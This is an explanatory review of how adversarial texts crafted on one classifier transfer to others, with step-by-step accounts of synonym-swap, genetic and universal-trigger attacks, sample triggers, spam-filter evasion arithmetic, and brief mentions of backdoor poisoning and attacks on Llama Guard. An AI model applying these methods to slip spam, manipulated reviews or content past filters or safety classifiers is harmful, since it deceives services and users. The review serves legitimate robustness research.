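# Transfer of adversarial text attacks between language models, and the risks for spam filters and sentiment analysis

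## What does it mean for an adversarial text to transfer?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, and shops and film sites use them to tell positive reviews from negative ones. An adversarial text is a message that someone has altered so that a classifier labels it wrongly but a person still reads it the same way. The alteration is called a perturbation, and it may be a swapped letter, a synonym or an extra phrase.

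An adversarial text transfers when an attacker crafts it to fool one model, the source model, and it also fools another, the target model. Researchers first saw this with images. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one neural network also fooled networks of the same design trained on different data. Papernot and colleagues later found the same effect between networks of different designs and between different kinds of learning algorithm. An attacker can therefore develop a text on a private model before trying it on the real system.

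### From message to label

The first step, tokenisation, splits a message such as "Claim your free prize today" into units, which may be whole words, word pieces or single characters, depending on the model. A lookup table then replaces each unit with a list of numbers, its embedding. Older systems counted how often each word occurred. Embeddings carry more information than these counts because words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*). For example, "prize" ends up near "reward".

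A model that works on whole words has a finite dictionary and gives every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) exploits this. If "prize" is spelled "pr1ze", a person can still read it, but the classifier receives the same embedding it would for any unfamiliar string.

The network turns the embeddings into a score for each class, and its architecture determines how. A convolutional network detects short local patterns such as "free prize". A recurrent network, commonly an LSTM, processes the words in order and keeps a running summary. A transformer such as BERT relates each word to the words around it.

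A spam filter then compares the spam score with a threshold. Suppose the example scores 0.97 and the filter blocks anything at 0.9 or above. A perturbation that lowers the score to 0.8 produces the miss the spammer wants, meaning that the filter labels spam as legitimate. A second filter that gives identical scores but has a threshold of 0.5 would still block the altered message. Whether a text transfers therefore depends partly on the threshold, which is not part of the network.

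Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, write this gap down as a margin. They worked with images, but the arithmetic is the same for mail:

margin = logit(p) − logit(τ), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score and τ is the threshold. The attacker has to push the margin below zero. For the message above, the margin is about 1.3 at a threshold of 0.9 and about 3.5 at the stricter threshold of 0.5, so the attacker has to lower it nearly three times as much to get past the stricter filter.

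Sentiment classifiers usually have no such setting. The commercial service that Li and colleagues use as their example returns confidence values for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" that add up to one, and the label with the highest value is chosen. An attacker may want an error in either direction. Sites use these labels when they rank films and products, so a seller would like complaints to count as praise, and a rival would like the reverse.

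### What counts as an adversarial text

Write f for the classifier, x for the original text and x' for the altered one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, define a successful attack by two conditions:

f(x') ≠ f(x) and d(x', x) ≤ ε

The edit must change the model's label while keeping the distance d between the original and edited texts within a limit ε. Zhang and colleagues also require that the model labelled the original correctly. Otherwise, an edit that corrected a wrong label would count as an attack.

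The distance d between an original text and its altered version is hard to measure. An image is a grid of numbers, so researchers can limit how much any pixel changes. For text they must choose among rough measures that give different results. Levenshtein distance counts the characters one must insert, delete or substitute. By that count "foolish" is one step from "fo0lish" but six from its synonym "silly". Counting changed words has the opposite weakness, because adding "not" to a sentence changes only one word but reverses the meaning. Any numerical limit is a stand-in for whether the two texts mean the same thing to a reader, which only human judges can settle.

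Perturbations come in four broad kinds, the smallest of which changes individual characters. For example, Li and colleagues alter "foolish" by inserting a space ("f oolish"), deleting a letter ("folish"), swapping two adjacent letters ("fooilsh") or substituting a lookalike character ("fo0lish").

Synonym attacks leave the spelling intact, so a spelling checker would not catch them. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, their paper on a software toolkit that collects published attacks. A BERT-based sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive, but a search algorithm found that replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the rating to 100% negative.

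A third kind adds words but leaves the original text unchanged. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) placed the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews, and the accuracy of their LSTM classifier on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. Any reader will notice the gibberish, but the review is still plainly favourable. The phrase is called a universal trigger because it works on many different reviews, so anyone can reuse it once it has been found.

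Full rewriting changes the text the most. For example, "I waited an hour and the soup was cold" might become "The soup had gone cold by the time it came, an hour after we ordered". The complaint is the same, but most of the words are different, so a limit on the number of edits is useless here. The attacker has to measure how much the meaning changes instead.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access to the target, often called white-box access, has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a given token changed. Wallace and colleagues found their triggers by starting with a filler such as "the the the" and repeatedly using the gradients to choose a replacement for each word. A company has this access when testing its own classifier, unlike a spammer trying to get past a mail provider's filter.

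A query attack needs only the target's outputs. The attacker submits a text, deletes or changes a word, and resubmits it to see how the output changes. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can tell whether an edit helped even when the label doesn't change. Progress is harder to see when the service returns only the label. In both cases, the service receives a series of nearly identical texts. Liu and colleagues point out that query limits and detection mechanisms can stop the attack, and on paid services every attempt costs money.

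In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the text entirely on a source model and then sends it to the target model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of images, uses a strict definition in which the attacker has full access to the source and never queries the target while crafting. The attacker can download the source model or, as *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes, train one on other data.

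Some experiments do not fit neatly into these categories. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Papernot and colleagues that queries the target for labels, trains a substitute model on them and only then crafts the attack. The target gives no feedback on the adversarial inputs, but the attacker has already learned a good deal about it from the labels. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu and colleagues craft their texts without consulting the target, but then allow themselves ten submissions per message and count a success if any one of them works. Ten is small next to the 100 queries they give to query attacks, but it can still raise the success rate a lot. If each candidate had a 20% chance and the chances were independent, at least one of the ten would succeed 89% of the time. Variants of one message tend to fail together, so the true gain is smaller, but a best-of-ten success rate still should not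 be compared directly with a single-attempt one. Ten tries may well be realistic for someone sending bulk mail, but not for someone who can post only one review.

### Three levels of transfer

Zhang and colleagues sort transfer by how much the source and the target differ:

1. The architecture is the same and the training data differ.
2. The architectures differ and the task is the same.
3. Both the architecture and the data differ.

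In 2019, Zhang and colleagues adapted the scheme from *Adversarial Examples* to text. The original scheme's third level was transfer between different tasks, such as from detecting objects in a picture to outlining them. The text version is closer to what an outside attacker faces, because a mail provider normally discloses neither the network behind its filter nor the mail it trained on. Zhang and colleagues found text attacks at all three levels, but judged that success still dropped drastically when a text was used beyond the model and data it was made for.

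*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) has an example of each of the first two levels. Its triggers came from an LSTM trained on SST, a set of film reviews. They cut accuracy by 18% to 34% on a second LSTM of the same design, trained on reviews from the film site IMDB, and by 14% to 51% on a BERT classifier trained on SST. The ranges overlap, so the levels are best read as a list of what differs, with no guarantee that each step is harder than the one before.

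At a level below the first, two models share architecture and data and differ only in the random numbers that training started from. Transfer is incomplete even between these models, which makes this case a useful baseline.

### Two ways to count

Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 texts that the source model labels correctly. After the attacker perturbs them, 600 fool the source model, and 240 of those also fool the target model. A second, weaker attack fools the source model on 300 texts, and 150 of those also fool the target model.

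| Measure | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on the source | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Transfer rate | 240 / 600 = 40% | 150 / 300 = 50% |
| End-to-end success | 240 / 1,000 = 24% | 150 / 1,000 = 15% |

The second attack has the higher transfer rate but does less damage. Both percentages are valid, so a reader who sees "40% transferred" in an abstract has to check which one it is.

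Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call the first kind of ratio, 240 out of 600, the most popular measure. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) sets out the argument for it. Let F be the source and G the target, with y the correct label. The transfer rate is then a conditional probability:

P( G(x') ≠ y | F(x) = G(x) = y and F(x') ≠ y )

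In words, it is the probability that the target misclassifies the altered text, given that both models classified the original correctly and the source misclassifies the altered text. The end-to-end figure is a joint probability, and it changes whenever the attack on the source gets stronger or either model gets more accurate. Researchers studying why texts transfer want to exclude those influences, while people running mail filters want to include them because what reaches the inbox depends on all of them together.

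Some studies also include inputs on which the attack failed to fool the source model. The formula in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) covers every input that both models got right before the attack. If 20 of the first attack's 400 failures fooled the target anyway, this formula would give 260 out of 1,000, or 26%.

The conditional formula requires the target to have labelled the original text correctly, which is easy to overlook. The 1,000 texts in the example were ones the *source* had labelled correctly. Suppose the target had already mislabelled 80 of the 600 before the attack and still mislabelled them afterwards. The attack then caused 160 errors among the 520 texts that the target had labelled correctly, which is 31%. The apparent rate was 40% because it also counted the target's 80 ordinary mistakes.

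Those mistakes can be frequent. Liu and colleagues report that, without any attack, their LSTM labelled 83.6% of one set of film reviews correctly, against 97.8% for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The language model Mistral-7B was right 75.0% of the time on a test of sorting news stories by topic. A study that ignored these mistakes could count up to a quarter of the stories as successful attacks even if the attacker had changed nothing. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only texts that were classified correctly before the attack, and Mamede and colleagues likewise count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

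Comparisons between targets must also account for how fragile each target is, because some models are easier to fool than others whatever the source. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) do this by training a twin of each target, identical except for its random starting point. They measure how often texts crafted on the twin fool the target, and subtract this base rate from the rate for other sources. In their illustration, texts crafted on model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time, while the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B. Subtracting gives −20 points for A and −10 for B, so by this measure C transfers better to B.

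## How often does text that fools one model fool a model of another design?

Yuan and colleagues altered news stories to fool one classifier and then tested them on others, using 63 classifiers in all. On average, about 35% of the stories that fooled the classifier they were made for also fooled another classifier. The rate depended heavily on the pair of classifiers. It reached 68% between networks that used the same pretrained embeddings, but BERT and related models mislabelled fewer than 17% of the stories altered to fool some word-based networks.

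The altered stories came from query attacks that swap words for synonyms until the label flips. These attacks may need hundreds of tries per text, but that hardly matters in a transfer attack because the attacker runs the search on a source model that he controls.

### How the search works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe the best-known of these programs, TextFooler. It first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls:

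importance(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

Here x is the text and F_y is the model's score for the correct label y. If deleting the word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the wrong label's score to the word's importance. It then sorts the words by importance and skips function words such as "the" and "when".

Suppose a model gives the review "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden" a score of 0.95 for "negative". Without "dull" the score is 0.70, and without "wooden" it is 0.85, so TextFooler tries to replace "dull" first. It collects up to 50 words whose embeddings are close to that of "dull". It drops those that are a different part of speech, and those that a separate network judges to change the sentence's meaning too much. If "muted" lowers the score the most, to 0.60, the label is still "negative", so TextFooler keeps "muted" and moves on to "wooden". If "stilted"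 then lowers the score to 0.45, the label flips and the search stops. When several candidates would flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original.

Most of TextFooler's effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

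PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, chooses a synonym for each word before ranking the words. It searches WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, for the synonym that lowers the correct label's score most. It multiplies that drop by a weight for how much the model relies on the original word, then swaps words in order of the product.

Both attacks are greedy, meaning that they make the best-looking swap at each step and do not go back. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* that, with a fixed order, swapping the three top-ranked words may fail when swapping only the first and third would have worked. A greedy attack also tends to change more words than it needs to.

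Alzantot and colleagues took a different route in 2018 with a genetic algorithm, which works on many altered versions of the text at once. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, set out the cycle for a similar attack of their own:

1. Make 60 versions of the text, each with up to five random swaps.
2. Score each version by how close the model is to changing its label.
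3. Pick pairs of parents at random, with better versions more likely to be picked.
4. Build a child from each pair by copying each parent's swaps with a probability of one half.
5. Add one more swap to the child, and repeat from step 2 until a label flips or the generations run out.

If one version of the text has "muted" and another has "stilted", a child version can inherit both, even if neither swap had much effect alone. In their form of the method, Alzantot and colleagues choose new words that are close to the old one in an embedding, then use a language model to remove any that do not fit the sentence.

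The genetic attack searches more widely than PWWS, so it succeeds more often but needs more queries. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, PWWS fooled the 63 models on 69% of news stories with 176 queries each, while the genetic attack fooled them on 82% with 381. The difference was larger against BERT, which PWWS fooled on 33% of stories and the genetic attack on 66%.

### Sixty-three models

Yuan and colleagues built sixty of the models by combining ten networks with six kinds of input. Four of the networks were convolutional networks (CNNs) with one, two, four or six layers. The other six were LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs, which read the text in both directions) with one, two or four layers. The input was whole words with random starting embeddings, whole words with one of three pretrained embeddings (GloVe, word2vec or fastText), single characters, or words and characters together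 through ELMo, a pretrained model that computes embeddings from context. The remaining three models were BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

Yuan and colleagues trained every model on MR and again on AG News, a set of short news items in four topics. They then attacked 1,000 random test texts on each source model and tested a random 500 of the successful adversarial texts on the other models. PWWS and the genetic attack chose from the same WordNet synonyms. They also switched off the genetic attack's language-model filter, which would have removed about 65% of its candidates.

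The researchers changed one thing at a time to find out which differences between models matter. One target, for example, was a two-layer, word-based LSTM with randomly initialized embeddings. To test the effect of architecture, they attacked it with adversarial texts from a BiLSTM and a CNN that matched it in everything else. To test the effect of embeddings, they used texts from LSTMs that differed from it only in their initial embeddings.

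The study subtracted the target's base rate from each result. The base rate is how often the target is fooled by texts crafted on its twin, a model that differs only in its random start. In the full results for news, this rate was 69% for a two-layer BiLSTM with fastText embeddings and 53% for the one-layer version. Even between twins, then, 31% and 47% of the texts failed to transfer.

The table gives the average shortfall from the base rate, in percentage points. A bigger number means that more texts failed to transfer because of the difference between the models.

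| What differs between source and target | News, PWWS | News, genetic | Reviews, PWWS | Reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

As Yuan and colleagues stress, the order is the same in every column, but the sizes of the shortfalls differ by a factor of four to eleven between the two attacks. Under the genetic attack, embedding and depth are only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, too little to support a ranking. The table also doesn't show whether a small shortfall arises because texts from the genetic attack transfer well to every model or because they transfer badly even to a twin. For an attacker who uses PWWS, the results fairly clearly favour matching the target's tokenisation first and its architecture second, while depth matters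 much less.

BERT is hard to place in this ranking because it differs from an LSTM in tokenisation (it reads word pieces) and in its pretraining on a huge body of text, as well as in architecture. The architecture row is therefore best read as a comparison between recurrent and convolutional networks.

### Words and characters

Between 39% and 50% of the adversarial news stories that fooled one word-based model also fooled another, whichever embeddings the two models used. Only 21% to 22% transferred from word-based models to character-based ones, and 23% to 26% transferred in the other direction. The rate between two character-based models was 39%, so these models share more weaknesses with each other than with word-based models.

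One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. Yuan and colleagues took a headline that began with "Storage", tried eight different substitutes for that word, and recorded how much each one lowered the log of the correct label's probability. For one word-based model, "entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing" all lowered it by exactly 0.58. Most likely, none of the five is in that model's dictionary, so the model gives them all the same "unknown" embedding. Substituting a rare synonym then amounts to deleting the word. For one of the character-based models, the same five words gave five different values, between 0.02 and 0.23, because that model receives the letters.

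If this is typical, many synonym attacks succeed on word-based models by swapping in synonyms that aren't in the model's dictionary. The resulting texts should also fool other models with a similar dictionary, but fail more often on models that read characters or word pieces. A spam filter that reads characters would therefore have some protection against an attacker who practises on word-based models. It would have much less against an attacker who practises on BERT, since 33% of the texts made to attack BERT fooled the character-based models.

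### Into BERT and out of it

Transfer also depends on direction. The table gives the average transfer rates, in percent, for PWWS attacks on news text, with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT grouped as one family.

| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: BiLSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| BiLSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
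| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Stories altered to fool an LSTM also fooled a model from the BERT family 19.0% of the time, and the rate in the opposite direction was 35.7%. Even the lower figure may overstate the attack's success, because it includes the target's ordinary mistakes. The BERT classifier that Jin and colleagues trained on AG News got 5.8% of the unaltered stories wrong.

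Part of the 16.7-point gap exists because LSTMs are easier to fool, whatever the source. We can roughly correct for this by comparing each transfer rate with the rate within the target's own family, shown on the table's diagonal. The correction is rough because the diagonal averages over models that differ in more than their random start. Transfer from LSTM to BERT is 20.6 points below the rate within the BERT family, while transfer from BERT to LSTM is 9.1 points below the rate among LSTMs. The difference between these shortfalls, 11.5 points, is the part of the gap that remains unexplained.

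Yuan and colleagues attribute the rest to how the models process text. In the headline about storage, most models depended on three words ("Storage", "servers" and "HP"), while the BERT family relied on more words. Swapping one or two keywords can therefore fool an LSTM without changing BERT's label. One headline is weak evidence for a general claim, but other measurements agree with it. To fool BERT on AG News, TextFooler had to change 22.0% of the words, compared with 18.6% for an LSTM. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that attacks with one to three changed words succeeded most often on a BiLSTM, then on BERT, then on RoBERTa. With four or more changes, the order was reversed. So a text changed enough to fool BERT will usually fool an LSTM too, but one changed just enough to fool an LSTM often won't fool BERT.

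It would be easy to conclude that attackers should always practise on BERT. But the transfer rate leaves out how hard it is to fool the source in the first place. PWWS fooled the study's representative LSTM on 64.1% of news stories and its BERT on 33.2%. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives a rough end-to-end success:

LSTM to BERT: 0.641 × 0.190 ≈ 12%

BERT to LSTM: 0.332 × 0.357 ≈ 12%

The asymmetry disappears. About 26% of attacks developed against a CNN would also fool an LSTM (0.761 × 0.343), far more than of those developed against BERT. The transfer rate matters most to a spammer, who can generate thousands of variants and discard those that fail on the source model. Someone who wants one particular review mislabelled needs the end-to-end rate, which also counts failures on the source model.

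Yuan and colleagues' table does not bear out their remark that texts crafted on BERT transfer "slightly worse" than others. Against LSTMs, texts from BERT did better than texts from CNNs (35.7% to 34.3%), and only texts from BiLSTMs, which are similar in design to LSTMs, did better still. Against CNNs, texts from BERT did as well as those from LSTMs and better than those from BiLSTMs. The remark is partly true for targets that read whole words, against which BERT's texts reached 33% to 35% and those from other word-based models 39% or more. Against character-based targets, BERT's texts did better, at 33% compared with about 22% for those from the word-based models.

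### Reviews and sentence pairs

Two smaller studies compared sentiment analysis with textual entailment, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Jin and colleagues used IMDB film reviews and the entailment set SNLI. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used Yelp restaurant reviews and MNLI, a more varied entailment set.

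Both papers report the target model's accuracy on the transferred texts, so lower accuracy means more transfer. The table converts these figures to error rates for the cases in which BERT was the target, and includes BERT's error rate on unaltered text for comparison. InferSent and ESIM are older, recurrent entailment models.

| Study | Texts | Source | BERT's errors on transferred texts | BERT's ordinary errors |
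|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | IMDB reviews | CNN | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | IMDB reviews | LSTM | 12.1% | 9.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | SNLI pairs | InferSent | 32.3% | 10.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | SNLI pairs | ESIM | 40.7% | 10.6% |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Yelp reviews | LSTM | 43.3% | 4.1% |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | MNLI pairs | ESIM | 27.4% | 15.7% |

Jin and colleagues describe their results as "a moderate degree of transferability", higher for entailment than for classification. The second half is right. The first half is generous for the film reviews, because BERT made barely more mistakes on the transferred reviews than on ordinary ones. (The comparison is approximate, since the ordinary errors come from a sample of all reviews and the transferred ones only from reviews that had fooled another model.)

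Liu, Yu and colleagues found more transfer for Yelp reviews than for MNLI. They called this consistent with the results of Jin and colleagues, who found the opposite. Both papers found that some texts transfer.

The Yelp results suggest that text length does not explain the pattern in the first paper. Yelp reviews are long, like IMDB reviews, and the attack on them changed about 5% of the words, no more than TextFooler changed on IMDB to fool BERT. Length could have mattered because SNLI sentences average eight words, so a single swap changes a large part of the input, while an IMDB review has over 200 words and TextFooler stops as soon as the source model is fooled.

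The more obvious difference is the attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues blank out a word and let RoBERTa fill the gap. They can also insert a word or merge two into one, and they follow ten promising versions of the text at a time. This may be a stronger search, but it may also change what the review says. Yang and colleagues warn that in "the food was ...", "good" and "bad" fit the gap equally well. The attack has a similarity threshold to prevent such swaps, but if some got through, both models would be right to change their label, and the result would look like transfer. Liu, Yu and colleagues asked people to label altered texts, and 77% of the news stories and 84% of the MNLI pairs kept their original label, but they did not run this check on Yelp. For now, neither paper is good evidence that one of the tasks is more exposed than the other.

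Jin and colleagues disagree with Yuan and colleagues and write that texts crafted on BERT transfer better, but their table doesn't support that either. On IMDB, a CNN mislabelled 25.1% of the reviews crafted on an LSTM and 15.9% of those crafted on BERT, while an LSTM mislabelled about the same share of reviews crafted on a CNN as on BERT. On SNLI, BERT was the better source for only one of the two target models and the worse source for the other.

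The asymmetry holds up much better. In all six of these two papers' model pairs that include BERT, more texts transferred out of BERT than into it. The differences range from 3 to 10 points, compared with 17 on AG News.

### Newer models

The transfer figures so far all come from models released in 2019 or earlier. More recent work has mostly attacked newer encoders directly. For example, the defence benchmark *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) still uses TextFooler to test BERT, RoBERTa and the later DeBERTa. On film reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of one of these models, without any defence, from 91.5% to 6.6%. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder, on recognising AI-written text. After training on altered examples, ModernBERT scored 0.998 against simple character changes and 0.962 against synonyms, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is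 guessing. Direct attacks can evidently fool newer encoders, but neither result shows how many texts that fool another model would also fool them.

The 2026 experiments with *SEP-Attack* measured transfer to three familiar targets: BERT, an LSTM and a CNN. For each target, Liu and colleagues crafted the texts on four other models. On AG News, the attacks fooled BERT on 58.8% of the stories, the LSTM on 63.2% and the CNN on 63.7%. These figures are not comparable with the 19.0% of Yuan and colleagues, because they are end-to-end rates with ten submissions per text, but they show that BERT's advantage can be small. One reason may be that the four models used to craft the attacks on BERT included its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. The choice of attack mattered far more than the choice of target. Under the same rules, an earlier method that also crafted texts on several models fooled BERT on only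 12.7% of the stories.

One backdoor attack also transferred well between related models. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the attacker plants poisoned examples in the target's training data and uses a source model to choose which examples to poison. BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT all worked well as sources against one another. An LSTM source generally did worse against these three, most clearly on IMDB. This attack works differently from word substitution, so it supports the asymmetry only indirectly.

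*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) concludes that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture, but its test could not have shown an effect of architecture because it included only one target architecture. The test took texts crafted to fool BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers and ran them on Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier built on a large language model. Between 1.8% and 3.1% transferred on one dataset, and between 8% and 15% on another. The rates on the first dataset were low because Llama Guard recognised only about 6.5% of its toxic comments before any attack, and a text counts as transferred only if the target classified it correctly before the attack.

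The closest modern parallel to the base rate comes from *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which compares a publicly released model called Laya with a fine-tuned version. On average over five families of injected text, attacks fooled Laya 56% of the time and the fine-tuned version 31%. But the same attacks tended to work best on both. Across 45 attack conditions, the rank correlation between the success rates was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. This correlation compares kinds of attack, so it does not give the share of individual texts that transfer. It does mean that an attacker can use the public weights to find out which attacks are worth trying on a company's own fine-tuned copy.

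## Does the attack survive when the target was trained on different data?

The attack can survive, but usually in a weaker form. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song and colleagues found phrases that fooled a classifier trained on one set of film reviews. The same phrases cut the accuracy of a matching classifier, trained on another set, by 18 to 29 points. Spam filters have held up better. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) wrote messages using one collection of mail and tried them on filters trained on another. At most 5.1% got through when the filter was built on BERT.

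"Different data" can mean different samples from one source or data from different sources. In the first case, a researcher might split the IMDB reviews in half and train a model on each half. The reviews differ, but they come from the same site, have similar lengths and are labelled by the same rule. In the second case, the researcher might train one model on IMDB and the other on SST, which consists of single sentences taken from reviews. These two models have little in common beyond the task. A spammer who practises on a public collection of mail is in the second situation.

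Papers often don't separate these cases from each other, or from a change of architecture. For example, *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) describes its targets as having "a different architecture or trained dataset". When a text fools such a target, it is unclear which difference the attack overcame.

Few studies change the data and keep the architecture fixed. Yuan and colleagues used film reviews and news, but those are separate tasks, and they never tested adversarial texts made for one on models trained for the other. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker could find a universal trigger using a model trained on data similar to the target's, but the models in each of their transfer tests shared one dataset. They left triggers that work across datasets for future research. Two years later, Song and colleagues studied such triggers with a variant of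 the same search method.

### Searching for a phrase that works on every review

Because a universal trigger has to work on many reviews, the search looks for the phrase t with the lowest average loss over all of them:

minimise over t: average over x of L(ỹ, f(t + x))

Here ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, x is a review, and t + x is the review with the phrase in front. The loss L is small when the model is confident in ỹ. With a dictionary of 10,000 words there are a trillion three-word phrases, far too many to try, so Wallace and colleagues use gradients to narrow the choice:

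1. Put "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding, averaged over the batch.
3. For every word w in the dictionary, estimate how the loss would change if w replaced the current word: (e_w − e_current) · g, where e is a word's embedding.
4. Run the most promising words through the model and keep those that lower the real loss most.
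5. Repeat with further batches until the phrase settles.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "the" at (0.1, 0.2), and the gradient were (−1.0, 0.5). Replacing "the" with a word at (0.6, 0.0) would change the loss by about 0.5 × (−1.0) + (−0.2) × 0.5 = −0.6. For a word at (0.3, 0.6), the estimated change is zero. These estimates are straight-line approximations, so step 4 checks them. Averaging over a batch makes the phrase universal, because a word that helps on one review and hurts on the next gets a score near zero.

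Wallace and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words from their triggers, because putting "awful" in front of a favourable review would change its meaning. When they searched for a trigger that would get negative reviews labelled positive, they found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, it fell to 46% with one trigger word and to 13% with ten.

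### Triggers that read like ordinary text

A filter could catch "zoning tapping fiennes" by word frequency alone. Song and colleagues found that its words occur an average of 14 times in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews.

They therefore search only among phrases that a text generator would produce. The generator, which they trained beforehand on a large body of English, turns a list of random numbers n into a short phrase. The attack adjusts the numbers and leaves the wording to the generator:

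n_new = Π( n + η ∇L )

L is now the loss for the *correct* label, so the attack increases it, in steps of size η. The generator produces gibberish if n moves too far from its starting point, so the operation Π brings n back to within a fixed distance of that point. Song and colleagues run the attack from 256 random starts and rank the resulting phrases by the classifier's accuracy plus a small penalty for wording to which the language model GPT-2 assigns low probability.

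The table gives results on the LSTM for which they made the triggers.

| Trigger | Reviews | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "but neither the" | positive | 89.0% | 43.0% |
| "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" | positive | 89.0% | 27.0% |
| "combined energy efficiency" | negative | 82.6% | 20.0% |
| "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" | negative | 82.6% | 8.6% |

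Requiring triggers to sound natural weakens the attack somewhat. Without that requirement, eight-word triggers from the method of Wallace and colleagues reduced accuracy to 15.5% on positive reviews and 2.9% on negative ones. The requirement also only partly succeeds, since raters judged 44% of the texts with natural triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for untouched text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later paper on sentiment analysis, still aims to find triggers that make sense.

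Song and colleagues also tried an attack without gradients. They drew 256 random phrases from the generator and kept the one that hurt the classifier most. With eight-word phrases, this cut accuracy to 43.2% on positive reviews and 39.7% on negative ones, so a good part of the damage comes from trying many phrases.

### From one set of film reviews to another

To test transfer, Song and colleagues trained a second LSTM of the same design on IMDB and a BERT classifier on SST. The next table gives each target's accuracy on unaltered reviews and how many points that accuracy fell with triggers made on the source model.

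| Source | Target | Positive: clean accuracy | Positive: drop | Negative: clean accuracy | Negative: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | 89.8% | 28.9 | 89.9% | 18.1 |
| LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | 89.0% | 33.7 | 82.6% | 30.1 |
| LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | 92.9% | 13.9 | 91.2% | 51.2 |
| BERT, SST | LSTM, SST | 89.0% | 41.3 | 82.6% | 25.3 |

In Song and colleagues' results, the range of 18 to 34 points for a change of dataset combines both directions of transfer, while the range of 14 to 51 points for a change of model covers only transfer from LSTM to BERT.

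Triggers made on SST still work against a classifier trained on IMDB, but they are much weaker there than on the LSTM they were made for. With an SST trigger, the IMDB classifier's accuracy fell from about 90% to 61% on positive reviews and 72% on negative ones. On the original LSTM, triggers of three to eight words had cut accuracy by 46 to 74 points.

The results don't show whether new data or a new architecture protects a target better. The attack still caused an average drop of 28 points when the dataset changed and 33 points when the model changed. But each average comes from four numbers, and the four for the change of model range from 14 to 51. A different phrase might well reverse the order.

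Review length also confounds the comparison. An eight-word trigger makes up a large part of the input when placed before a single SST sentence, but only a small part when placed before an IMDB review. The drops were larger for transfer to SST than to IMDB for both kinds of review, as expected if long reviews dilute the trigger. Some of the apparent protection from new data may therefore be due to longer text.

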